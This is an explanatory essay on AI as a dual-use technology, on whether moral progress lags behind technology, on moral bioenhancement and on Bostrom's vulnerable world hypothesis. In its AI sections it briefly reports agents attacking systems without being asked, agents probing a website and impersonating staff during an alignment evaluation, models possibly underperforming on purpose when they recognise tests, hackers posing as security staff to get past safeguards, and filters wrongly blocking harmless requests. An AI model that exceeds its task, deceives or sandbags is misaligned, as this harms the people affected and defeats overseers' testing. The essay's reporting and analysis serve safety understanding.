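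The size of the theft is a poor measure of uplift. If the thieves could have reached the two computers some other way, the AI tool may have done little more than save them time; otherwise, the whole theft may have depended on it. Researchers can test this kind of question in an uplift trial by using a comparison group, but investigators cannot rerun a crime without the AI. The tool also belonged to the victim, so restricting AI sales to criminals would not have kept it from the thieves.

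*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that "uplift" covers beneficial gains in ability as well as dangerous ones. The novices who learned to grow cells six days sooner gained a skill that medical research needs. Most safety trials measure how much a model improves performance on a worrying task, so someone still has to judge how much of that improvement would be used for harm.

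### One skill for charity and fraud

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat with an AI or a human. AI moved their ratings 4.6 points further than elite debaters, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and been paid to prepare for eight hours.

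In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after chatting with Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser. The canvassers' company had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

AI's advantage seems to come from the volume of information it produces. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters, and arrived almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human length and speed, it was only as persuasive as debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how much people changed their views, whether or not the claims were accurate. People were barely more likely to suspect lying when more of the claims were false.

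The same skill could therefore help a fraudster as well as a charity, and neither needs special equipment. Fake pictures could make a fraud more convincing. Epoch AI found that Americans correctly identify AI-generated images from recent models only 54% of the time, close to chance.

AI's average effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later, and Hackenburg and colleagues could no longer detect any effect on donations after about four and a half months. This fading is more reassuring about elections than about fraud, because a fraudster needs victims to believe the story only until they pay. The participants had also agreed to long conversations as part of a paid study, whereas a stranger online may not be able to hold anyone's attention for fourteen minutes.

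### What sets AI apart from earlier technologies

The first difference is generality. Export controls on uranium centrifuges burden few people because few people need one, whereas restricting a general AI model affects everyone who uses it for other purposes. Even a narrow AI application can have both beneficial and harmful uses. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) describes AI simulations of crowds at large events, which could help officials plan an evacuation or help an attacker cause the most harm.

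AI also supplies labor, which a published genome or code-breaking method does not. Aum Shinrikyo had to recruit trained chemists, but anyone who can run one copy of a model can run more if they have enough computers. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an estimate that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist, an upper bound that assumes the agents run on cheap models.

Developers cannot recall open-weight models, and Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best ones able to run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less on several measures. If the same gap holds for dangerous abilities, a safeguard on a company's own servers protects society for about a year. Defenders can use that time, but unlike control over plutonium, the protection expires.

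Meanwhile, the cost is falling quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. The cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, leaving 53% of it each time. Over four quarters that gives:

0.53<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.079, or about one-thirteenth of the original cost

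At that rate, the cost of the AI work in an operation would fall from $10,000 to about $770 after one year and about $60 after two. The cost of DNA sequencing, often cited for its steep decline, fell only a quarter as fast. Roodman and Bye warn that test scores are an imperfect guide to real costs, and that the decline slows as a given level of performance gets older. Money and computing power can still be a chokepoint at the frontier, but only a weak one for abilities that are a couple of years old.

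Safeguards also face the problem of inferring intent from a request. A chemical inspector can compare a factory's purchases with its products, but an AI company often sees only text, and a security engineer testing her own network may type the same words as a thief. The hackers in Anthropic's 2025 case posed as employees of a legitimate security company. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive biological information despite the models' safeguards.

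Stricter filters block more honest users. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 of every 10 million requests are malicious, and that a filter catches 99% of those while wrongly blocking one in a thousand harmless requests. It would block 99 malicious requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about 1% of its blocks would be justified. Better filters can reduce this problem. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests than its predecessor, with safeguards that Anthropic calls equally strong. If Anthropic is right, more than half of the earlier blocks were probably unnecessary.

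### Harm without a misuser

The definitions of dual use assume that someone chooses the purpose, as when a terrorist decides to poison people or an army puts chlorine in a bomb. Bengio and colleagues classify such cases as malicious use. They have separate categories for malfunctions, which include loss of control over an AI system, and for systemic risks, such as damage to the labor market or to people's ability to make their own choices.

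An AI system can pursue aims that nobody gave it. Developers train a model instead of writing its behavior line by line, and training can produce tendencies they did not intend. For example, a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to. Another possible case came in October 2026, when agents probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated staff. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) reports that this happened during another organization's alignment evaluation, a test of whether AI systems behave as people intend, and that the agents accessed no private data. Screening customers for bad intentions would have helped little, because the people running the agents were testing them for safety.

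Treating the AI system itself as the misuser would preserve the concept of dual use but remove most of its practical value. Controls on dual-use technology work by keeping a tool from people who would misuse it, which is impossible when the tool and the misuser are the same system. Its developers instead have to change how it behaves, limit what it can reach, or be able to shut it down.

Loss of control also differs somewhat from an ordinary accident, because a model may behave differently when it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. This makes misuse research less reliable too. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* warns that a model may underperform in an uplift trial that it recognizes, which would make it look safer than it is.

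Gradual harm is even harder to describe as dual use, because every user may have a legitimate purpose. An employer that replaces its junior staff with AI has not misused it, but if thousands do the same, young people may have no way to learn a profession. Likewise, each charity that adopts a persuasive chatbot may do some good, but together they may leave people unable to keep up with the chatbots' claims.

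Honest mistakes can also cause serious harm. Luo and colleagues give the example of governments that use AI simulations to predict how immigrants would respond to a policy. A hostile government could use an accurate simulation to make deportations more effective, which is a standard dual-use worry. But an inaccurate simulation could harm the same people even if the government using it means well, and once the prediction enters the official record, later officials may treat it as fact.

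### What dual use hides when it is the only framing

A government that thought about AI only as a dual-use technology would spend most of its effort separating good users from bad ones. It would reserve the strongest models for trusted companies and agencies. That makes sense against terrorists, but it does nothing about a system that its own developers cannot control. Trusted organizations would be running that system, so the worst failure could happen at a careful, well-intentioned laboratory.

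The dual-use framing also draws attention away from suppliers. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies behind persuasive AI could decide which positions their models will argue for. Power could then shift to those companies even if every citizen had equal access to the models, and an official looking for misuse by customers would not detect it.

Good and bad uses of AI are often the same activity seen by different people. Dual-use language can obscure this by making them sound like separate activities, as if a regulator could simply keep one and remove the other. When a chatbot persuades someone to give 21 pence more to a children's charity by overwhelming them with claims, the charity may call it fundraising and the donor may later call it manipulation. A rule about the user's purpose would not settle the dispute, because both sides agree on what the purpose was.

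## What it means for moral progress to lag behind technology

Dual use does not explain why people would fail to prevent the harm a technology can do. The usual explanation is that moral progress lags behind technology, so each generation has more power than it can manage well. The modern form of this claim is about a century old, and its proponents disagree about what is lagging.

### A century of warnings

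The American sociologist William Ogburn set out the theory of "cultural lag" in 1922. He separated material things, such as houses, factories and machines, from the customs, beliefs and laws people use to adjust to them. He argued that in modern times the material things usually change first, and people keep the old customs for years after those customs have stopped working.

His main case was industrial accidents, which killed an estimated 28,000 American workers in 1917. Machines had made work more dangerous, but for decades an injured worker who wanted compensation usually had to sue. An Illinois state commission found that only 53% of compensated workers were paid within two years. States later passed laws that made payment almost automatic and gave employers a financial reason to prevent accidents. Germany introduced compulsory accident insurance in 1884, while the first American state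 law to survive in the courts dates from 1911, so the machines alone cannot have determined the length of the delay.

The lag Ogburn described was mostly in institutions. Late in his book, he also asked whether culture had outrun humans' biological nature. Floyd Allport called this question vital in his 1924 review, *Social Change*.

Bertrand Russell put more of the blame on human nature. His *Icarus or The Future of Science* (Russell, 1924) replied to *Daedalus or Science and the Future* (Haldane, 1924), a hopeful talk about science that the biologist J. B. S. Haldane gave in Cambridge in 1923. Russell compared people to dogs, which overeat when food is plentiful because they inherited the fierce hunger that wolves need when food is scarce. He argued that people likewise inherited an appetite for power and rivalry, which industry now lets them indulge. He wrote that science "has not given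 men more self-control, more kindliness."

Russell also blamed institutions. He thought industry had organized economies by nation, so businesses competed in national groups and drew their governments into the competition. His only solid hope was that one power, perhaps the United States, would dominate the world and slowly turn its rule into an orderly world government, which he expected to be cruel at first.

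The German philosopher Günther Anders thought the hydrogen bomb had exposed a limit on what people can feel. In *Reflections on the H Bomb* (1956), he wrote of modern man that "his capacity for action has outgrown his emotional, imaginative, and moral capacities." In his view, a person can repent of one murder or mourn one victim, but not a million, so the size of the crime makes it easier to commit. The division of labor also makes it easier, because each specialist does a small job conscientiously and never sees the whole. Replacing the leaders would not help because, as Anders argued in a 1957 essay that the website Aphelis reprints in part, those who control the bomb are as unable to imagine its effects as everyone else.

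Hans Jonas, another German-born philosopher, was more concerned with knowledge. Older moral rules, such as loving one's neighbor, dealt with living people nearby, and an ordinary person could usually tell what the rules required. Modern technology affects the whole planet and people not yet born. In *Technology and Responsibility*, Jonas (1972) argued that this makes knowledge a duty, but that "the predictive knowledge falls behind the technical knowledge" that gives people their power. He also thought existing ethics lacked the principles to settle what the living owe to future generations or to nature.

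Carl Sagan combined these worries in *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), writing that "we have become powerful without becoming commensurately wise." The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord built *The Precipice* (2020) around the same thought. By wisdom he means patience, foresight, concern for future people, and the ability to act together. As an example of the shortfall, he notes that the Biological Weapons Convention had a yearly budget of $1.4 million, less than an average McDonald's restaurant. Ord argues that humanity entered its most dangerous period with the first nuclear test in July 1945, and he puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about one in six.

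Popes have made the argument too. In *Laudato Si'* (2015), Pope Francis wrote that technological development "has not been accompanied by a development in human responsibility, values and conscience." His successor, Leo XIV, devoted his first encyclical, a formal letter of Catholic teaching, to protecting the human person in the age of AI. He signed it, *Magnifica Humanitas*, on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII had responded to industrial poverty by defending fair wages, workers' associations and some protection by the state. The date therefore links AI to the kind of delay that Ogburn studied. In October 2026, Catholic World News reported, Leo XIV told AI scientists that many of the ethical principles for AI are already known and that institutions, especially international ones, are needed to put them into practice. His remark places more of the shortfall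 in institutions than Francis did when he wrote about conscience.

### Motives, understanding and institutions

These warnings contain three different claims. Russell and Anders mostly make a claim about motives, that people care too little, or about too few others. Jonas mostly makes one about understanding, that people do not know what is right or what will happen. Ogburn mostly makes one about institutions, that people cannot act together on what they already know and want.

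Syria's use of sarin at Khan Shaykhun in 2017 was a failure of motives, because the government knew what the gas would do and had already joined a treaty that provided for inspections.

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, came into wide use before people understood their dangers. Companies adopted them from the 1930s because they were safer to handle than earlier refrigerants, and chemists did not warn until 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer. Kinder engineers would have made the same choice because they would not have known about the harm. After the warning, governments took 13 years to agree on a treaty to phase the gases down.

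Climate change fits the institutional claim better. A 2024 study by Peter Andre and colleagues, covering 125 countries, found that 69% of people said they would give 1% of their income to fight it. On average, though, people guessed that only 43% of others in their country would. Some of the 69% would surely not contribute in practice, but people who expect others not to contribute have a reason not to do so themselves, however much they care.

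The remedy depends on what is lagging. Anders wanted people to practice "spiritual exercises" to stretch their moral imagination, though he admitted that nobody knew whether it could stretch far enough. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu would add biomedical changes to people's moral traits. A shortage of understanding calls for research into effects and ethics, and for caution until the results arrive. Jonas proposed that when the stakes are very high, people should give a forecast of disaster more weight than a forecast of success. The remedies for weak institutions are treaties, inspectors, liability and agencies with enough staff to enforce the rules.

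A remedy for one shortfall can make another more dangerous. Better forecasts help an aggressor plan, and a world government run by the rivalrous statesmen Russell described would give them more to fight over. Generous people can do great harm if they are wrong about the effects of what they build. Russell also saw that any plan to improve motives is circular. He imagined physiologists injecting the world's rulers to make them benevolent, but noted that the physiologists would have to inject themselves first, since unkind ones would rather earn titles by making soldiers fiercer.

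### What counts as moral progress

Moral progress here means a lasting improvement in moral beliefs, motives, conduct or institutions. A vaccine that ends a disease makes the world better, but it is not moral progress unless people also come to treat one another better.

Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell developed one of the fullest accounts of moral progress in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018). They recognize several kinds, including better reasoning and dropping prohibitions that had no good basis, but they concentrate on inclusion, the widening of moral concern beyond one's own group. Fabiano (2020), in *Technological moral enhancement or traditional moral progress?*, explains why they call this widening an anomaly. On the usual evolutionary account, groups of early humans competed, so natural selection favored people who cooperated with insiders and distrusted outsiders. That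 makes it hard to explain why abolitionists campaigned for strangers on other continents.

Buchanan and Powell reply that the origin of a trait does not determine how flexible it is now. They suggest that people evolved to respond to their surroundings, becoming suspicious of outsiders where disease, scarcity and violence were common and more open where life was safe. If they are right, culture can widen moral concern a good deal without biological change.

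Philip Kitcher offers a rival account in *Moral Progress* (2021) and earlier work. He regards ethics as something people invented to solve the problems of living together, above all their failures to respond to one another's needs. In his view, people make moral progress when they overcome one of these problems, and they can do this without a picture of a perfect society, just as a doctor can cure pneumonia without a theory of perfect health.

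The gap between technological and moral progress can look different depending on whether moral progress is measured by inclusion or by problems solved. Suppose two hostile countries sign an arms treaty purely out of fear and keep to it for fifty years. They have solved a serious problem of living together, but their moral concern has not widened to include each other's citizens. If their citizens instead grew fond of each other while their missiles stayed on alert, moral concern would have widened without solving the problem.

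Skeptics doubt that moral progress is a single quantity. A society may free its slaves and also begin to confine billions of animals, and there is no agreed way to weigh one change against the other. A society has made progress if it becomes better in some respects and worse in none, but if it improves in some and worsens in others, there may be no answer to whether it has progressed overall. A skeptic can therefore accept that abolition was an improvement and still deny that morality as a whole advances at a single rate.

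People also judge the past by their own standards, which makes their own time look advanced. Even someone who warns that morals are lagging can share in the lag without noticing. For example, in the same book where he lamented the shortage of kindness, Russell expected governments to sterilize people they considered unfit to be parents. He foresaw that officials would abuse this power, but he called its first use, to reduce "imbecility", "a most desirable object." Most readers would now regard that view as a moral error.

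### What "faster" could mean

Anderson (2025) makes the boldest version of the comparison in *Technologists & Ethicists*, describing moral evolution, if it exists, as "a process of glacial slowness" while technology develops "at warp speed". He concedes that "progress" is a highly problematic word in ethics. The comparison is also difficult because technology and morality share no unit. We can compare the speeds of a car and a bicycle because both cover miles, but we have no common measure for an increase in transistors and the end of child labor.

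Whether moral progress lags behind technology can depend on the measures chosen. Passenger jets fly no faster than they did in the 1960s, while the share of Americans who told Gallup that same-sex marriages should be legally valid rose from 27% in 1996 to about 70% in 2021. Many moral measures also have a limit. Slavery was legal across most of the world in 1780, and the number of countries where it was legal reached zero when Mauritania abolished it in 1981. That number cannot fall further, whereas computing power is not near any such limit, so a chart of the two would show technology pulling ahead even if the moral change was complete.

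Ogburn had a version of this problem when he tried to measure the lag in American forestry. He could date its end fairly well, because the government took up conservation in the early 1900s. The start was harder to date because it depended on when Americans ought to have stopped clearing forests without restraint. He thought some protection was due early in the nineteenth century and a full policy by about 1875, and settled on a lag of at least 25 years. Counting from the earlier date would have given nearly a century. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* reports that critics attacked the theory as subjective, and attributes its long survival to letting social scientists take sides while appearing impartial. Technology also does not always change first. According to *Cultural Lag*, Ogburn himself cited early Buddhist India as a place where religion drove the other changes.

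It is more workable to ask, for one technology at a time, whether people's motives, knowledge and institutions together restrain its use enough to keep the harm below a tolerable level. This requires no common unit for moral and technological progress. The gap could widen even while morals improve, if the power available grew faster than restraint.

If a thousand people can carry out an attack and each has a one in ten million chance of trying in a given year, the chance that someone tries that year is about one in 10,000. If technology then gives a million people the ability, the yearly chance rises a hundredfold, to about one in 100, even if moral education has made each person ten times less likely to try.

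This reading still requires a moral judgment about how much harm is tolerable and whose harm counts. It is also narrower than the claim that morality in general trails technology in general. Three cases suggest that restraint may be adequate for one technology and far too weak for another.

### Slavery, factory farms and the bomb

Technology greatly expanded American slavery before it was abolished. The cotton gin, which Eli Whitney patented in 1794, separated cotton fiber from seed so quickly that growing cotton became profitable across the South. The enslaved population rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly 4 million in 1860. Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, had signed a protest against slavery in 1688, appealing to the rule that people should treat others as they wish to be treated. Slaveholders had strong financial reasons to ignore this argument, and the law protected them, so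 a lack of understanding was not the main obstacle to ending slavery.

Abolition is still the best evidence that moral concern can widen dramatically. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807, and Brazil, the last country in the Americas to abolish slavery, did so in 1888. Technology helped here too, as British campaigners in 1788 and 1789 printed thousands of copies of a diagram showing how captives were packed into the slave ship *Brookes*, which let people who had never seen such a ship picture the crossing. But Fabiano points out that abolition was slow and met violent resistance, including the American Civil War. Buchanan and Powell's example is therefore better evidence that morals can change without biomedical help than that they can change in time.

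Factory farming, by contrast, suggests that moral progress has lagged behind technology. In the 1920s farmers learned to add vitamin D to chicken feed, which let them keep birds indoors all year, and breeders later produced chickens that grow much faster. In a 2014 study, Martin Zuidhof and colleagues raised different strains on the same feed. At eight weeks, birds of a 1957 strain weighed about 0.9 kilograms and birds of a 2005 strain about 4.2. Farmers now slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, most of them chickens.

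Moral beliefs about animals improved over the same period. Britain passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822, and the European Union banned the barest cages for laying hens from 2012. But if these animals' suffering matters, conduct still got worse overall, because farmers could confine many more of them. The farmers were trying to produce cheap meat, and no terrorist or dictator was involved. Someone who thinks animals have little moral standing will see no failure of restraint here, so this case depends more on moral understanding than the others do.

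Restraint in using nuclear weapons has been adequate so far. No government has exploded one in war since 1945, although the weapons became far more powerful in the first two decades. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes this largely to a moral taboo. Public opinion gives that explanation mixed support. In a 2017 study, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino described a hypothetical war with Iran to a sample of Americans, and a clear majority approved of a nuclear strike that would kill 2 million Iranian civilians to save 20,000 American soldiers. This result fits Anders's view. Deterrence, the caution of a few leaders and luck may have done more to prevent nuclear strikes than any widening of moral concern.

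The record is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the chance of nuclear war were 5% a year, a run of 81 peaceful years would be very unlikely. If it were 1% a year, such a run would be quite ordinary:

0.99<sup>81</sup> ≈ 0.44

If restraint kept the risk of nuclear war at 1% a year, a war would still be more likely than not over the next century, and few people would call that restraint adequate.

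One episode suggests that Anders was too pessimistic about imagination. In November 1983 about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. For an evening, the film helped viewers imagine such an attack, as Anders had hoped spiritual exercises would. President Reagan saw the film in advance and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Four years later he signed a treaty eliminating a class of nuclear missiles, though he had other reasons to sign and nobody can show that the film changed his policy.

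Technology may also improve morals less directly. If Buchanan and Powell are right that safety and plenty make people more open to outsiders, then fertilizer and vaccines have probably contributed to moral progress. But by the same account, a pandemic or a war would bring back the fear and scarcity that narrow people's concern, so a society that failed to restrain one dangerous technology might be less able to restrain the next.

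## Whether better morals would make powerful technology safe

If people's morals are too weak for the technology they hold, one remedy is to improve their morals. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu have argued since 2008 that education will not do this quickly enough, so scientists should also look for drugs, genetic changes or other biological means of making people more moral, which they call moral bioenhancement. *Unfit for the future* (Savulescu and Persson, 2012) summarizes their book of the same name and presents the argument as four premises and a conclusion.

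1. People can do harm more easily than they can do good.
2. Technology increases both powers, and the power to harm is now overwhelming.
3. Human moral psychology evolved for small groups and cannot manage such power.
4. Moral education works too slowly to correct this.

Conclusion: researchers should explore biological ways to improve people's morals, alongside education.

Savulescu and Persson call only for research into moral enhancement, and they admit that this research has barely begun and may never produce anything. They want to pursue it anyway because they think humanity already has the means to end worthwhile life on Earth.

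### Harm, help and smallpox

In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu (2011) defend the first premise with the example of a driver. Anyone with a car could kill several people today by driving into a crowd. Few drivers will ever have the chance to save as many, because they would have to come across people in danger and be able to remove the danger.

In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), the bioethicist John Harris rejects the premise. He cites Jasper Schuringa, an airline passenger who jumped on a man trying to set off a bomb in December 2009 and probably saved all 290 people on board within minutes. His larger example is smallpox, which killed 300 to 500 million people in the twentieth century. The World Health Organization stepped up its vaccination campaign in 1967 and wiped out the disease in about ten years. Smallpox has not returned, so the campaign still saves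 lives every year.

Persson and Savulescu reply that Schuringa could save the passengers only because someone else had tried to kill them. The smallpox campaign had to reach every country, including the worst governed. An attacker could start a global epidemic much faster by releasing a modified virus at major airports, and would need less knowledge than the people who develop a vaccine.

Persson and Savulescu compare a life to a house of cards because it depends on many conditions at once. Removing any one condition ends the life, while rescuing someone from one danger leaves the others in place. A nuclear superpower could therefore make worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever, which they call Ultimate Harm, but nobody could guarantee that such life continues forever.

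The eradication of smallpox is good evidence that organized people can do more good than harm over several decades. It is less reassuring about Ultimate Harm, which would leave no one to organize a recovery. The premise is doubtful as a rule about daily life but plausible for the catastrophes that worry Persson and Savulescu.

Harris accepts that technology may give individuals more power to destroy, but he doubts that wickedness is the main danger. He cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who warned that just one of the "global village idiots" could be too many. Kind people can be careless, and better motives would not give them the means to deflect an asteroid. Harris would rather speed up science through cognitive enhancement, meaning drugs and other aids to thinking. He warns that people would die every day while the world waited for moral enhancement.

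Persson and Savulescu answer that they never proposed to wait, since finding the treatments will take science. They also think moral improvement is necessary for safety but not sufficient. But they speculate that technological progress since about the middle of the twentieth century has been for the worse overall, as long as people cannot handle its most destructive products responsibly. Smallpox was eradicated in the same period, so only someone who gives very great weight to the risk of losing everything could agree.

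### Minds made for small groups

Savulescu and Persson write that for most of human history, people lived in groups of no more than about 150. They learned to help their friends, distrust strangers and think about the near future. People also feel less responsible for harm they cause as part of a crowd. All of these habits make people less inclined to prevent climate change, because billions of polluters each add an undetectable amount of carbon dioxide, and the main victims will be foreigners and people not yet born.

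Savulescu and Persson doubt that voting will correct the bias. According to the jury theorem, if voters judge independently and each is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, the majority in a large enough electorate is almost certain to choose correctly. With 10,001 voters who are each right 51% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if a shared bias lowers each voter's chance to 49%, the majority is right only about 2% of the time.

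Buchanan and Powell argue in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* that an evolved trait need not be fixed, since people become more open to outsiders when life is safe. They grant that the world's problems are grave enough to justify research into moral bioenhancement, and see "nothing wrong with having another arrow in our quiver," but they object to giving bioenhancement priority over cultural reform. A treatment could solve global problems only if most of the world took it quickly, which would risk side effects and coercion.

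Persson and Savulescu (2019), in *The evolution of moral progress and biomedical moral enhancement*, accept that hostility to outsiders rises and falls with circumstances, but argue that people who no longer fear strangers may trade with them without caring about them for their own sake. Trade cannot widen concern to future generations, because people who do not yet exist have nothing to offer. Laws could force the living to sacrifice for them, but voters who care little about the future are unlikely to support such laws.

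Persson and Savulescu support the fourth premise, that education is too slow, by arguing that readers can still learn important things about morality from the Buddha and Socrates, while the physics of that time is hopelessly out of date. This is weak evidence, because students still learn Euclid's geometry even though mathematics has advanced enormously since then. Harris points out that education, law and public disapproval have greatly reduced racism within a century. Persson and Savulescu answer with the mass killings in Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia in the 1990s, which they take as a sign that hatred of outsiders can return when conditions worsen. The killings show how fragile cultural progress can be, but they don't show that a drug would make it more durable.

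### Freedom and the choice of treatment

Harris's best-known objection is about freedom. He writes, "There is no virtue in doing what you must," and quotes Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God makes people "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall".

Persson and Savulescu reply by considering two views of free will. If people can be free even when earlier causes fully determine their choices, then a treatment that leads them to do what they already think right would leave them as free as a naturally kind person, who also finds cruelty unthinkable. If people are free only when earlier causes do not fully determine their choices, then no treatment could fully determine them either. *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, another reply to Harris, adds that people who are capable of being good may still want help resisting temptation.

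These replies work best for people who choose the treatment. In 2008 Persson and Savulescu wrote that moral enhancement should be compulsory if anyone made it safe and effective. *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* reports that they have since moved away from this position. It also explains that the people most likely to cause Ultimate Harm are the least likely to volunteer. Without compulsion, Persson and Savulescu have no obvious way to reach them.

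Persson and Savulescu also imagined a "God Machine", a computer that would predict people's decisions and block only the most atrocious ones. Their *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016) argues that the machine would leave people a great deal of freedom and that protecting victims justifies the loss of the rest. Harris's *Moral Blindness* (2016) questions whether anything that takes away the choice to be good can count as moral enhancement. The machine would stop a murder without improving the would-be murderer, so it seems closer to policing than to moral enhancement.

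No existing treatment would improve people's morals enough to make powerful technology safe. Carter and Gordon, in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, list oxytocin, a hormone that researchers have linked to trust, and certain antidepressants among the candidates. Persson and Savulescu concede that oxytocin tends to make people kinder mainly to their own group, so patients would also have to reason about why race or sex should not matter. Harris fears that a drug strong enough to dull bad aversions would also dull good ones, such as the aversion to torturers. *Better living through chemistry* objects that if improving someone's mood counts as moral enhancement, then alcohol and ecstasy are moral enhancers too.

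The people who select and pay for a treatment would have the flaws it is meant to cure. Bertrand Russell saw this difficulty in 1924, and Savulescu and Persson call it the bootstrapping problem. A government might choose to enhance obedience and describe it as public spirit. Savulescu and Persson admit that such misuse is a serious risk, but think the situation is desperate enough to justify the research.

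Fabiano suggests that a technology that helped defenders of slavery see enslaved people as their equals might have prevented the American Civil War. But slaveholders dominated the governments of the Southern states and had strong reasons to refuse it. Carter and Gordon quote a dilemma from the bioethicist Elizabeth Fenton: enhancement research adds to the knowledge a malicious minority could use, but stopping it gives up the hoped-for cure. Kudlek (2022) reviewed the debate in *Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement* and found no consensus on any important part of it.

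### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Even if someone solved these problems and made most people kinder, that might not be enough to make powerful technology safe. Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and gray ones are moderately harmful or bring both benefits and harms. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back after drawing it, and so far nobody has drawn a black one.

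The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, it says that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization "extremely likely", unless civilization first "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation Bostrom means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade, or something equally bad. The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

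- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
- The world has no reliable way to make countries cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have widely varied motives. Many pursue their own interests, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

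Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be sure that it is false. The hypothesis does not imply that civilization is doomed, since civilization could leave the default condition in time.

In Bostrom's main thought experiment, "easy nukes", Leo Szilard discovers in 1933 that anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Szilard cannot warn other physicists without spreading the secret. A government could ban nuclear physics, but students forced out of the subject would wonder why, and some would guess correctly. After the first cities are destroyed, the authorities might confiscate glass and batteries, raid homes and execute people on the spot for possession. Bostrom calls this the optimistic version; in the pessimistic one, societies break up into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

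He distinguishes four types of vulnerability.

| Type | Who causes the devastation | Why they do it | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups | Unusually destructive motives | Easy nukes |
| 2a | A few powerful actors, usually states | Strong incentives, such as fear of being attacked first | A safe nuclear first strike |
| 2b | A great many ordinary people | Small private gains | Much worse global warming |
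| 0 | People who expect the benefits to outweigh the costs | A hidden danger | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

A Type 1 vulnerability depends on both how easy a weapon is to make and how destructive it is. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If they could make a germ capable of killing billions with the same effort, Bostrom thinks civilization would probably fall within a few years.

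In Type 2a, fairly normal leaders have reasons to do terrible things. During the Cold War, both superpowers hid missiles on submarines, so neither could expect to destroy the other's whole arsenal in a surprise attack. If submarines had been easy to track, the side that fired first might have escaped retaliation, so each would have had reason to fire before the other did. Bostrom gives a similar example from AI. The leading developer in a race to superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, might launch an unsafe system to avoid losing the lead to someone more reckless.

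Type 2b does not require powerful actors. For example, if the climate were several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases, ordinary driving and heating might have warmed the world by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius.

Type 0 can result from a mistake alone, without bad motives or a conflict of interest. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release about 6 megatons of energy. It released 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, scientists also calculated whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom considers it lucky that they got this right.

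### What a tenfold moral improvement would buy

The mathematics of Type 1 shows why moral progress may not be enough. Suppose *N* people have the means to carry out a catastrophic attack, and each does so in a given year with a small, independent probability *p*. The chance of at least one attack that year is approximately:

1 − exp(−*Np*)

Let *N* be one million and *p* one in a million (both invented figures). Then *Np* is 1 and the yearly risk is 63%. Suppose moral improvement makes each person ten times less likely to attack, which is more than any reformer could expect to achieve in a generation. *Np* falls to 0.1 and the risk to 9.5%. But if the technology then becomes cheap enough for ten million people to use, *Np* returns to 1 and the risk to 63%.

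Even if access never grew, the improvement would mostly delay an attack, raising the average wait from about one year to about ten. To keep the risk over a century to 10%, *p* would have to fall to about one in a billion, roughly a thousandfold improvement.

Average morals can also improve without reducing the risk. Suppose the danger comes entirely from 1,000 of the million people, each with a one in a thousand chance of attacking in a given year. The yearly risk is still about 63%, and a treatment that made the other 999,000 perfectly moral would not change it. Persson and Savulescu recognize that a tiny minority is enough, which is why they wanted enhancement to reach everyone. The formula is only a rough guide because real attackers are not independent; they copy one another and react to the same wars and ideologies.

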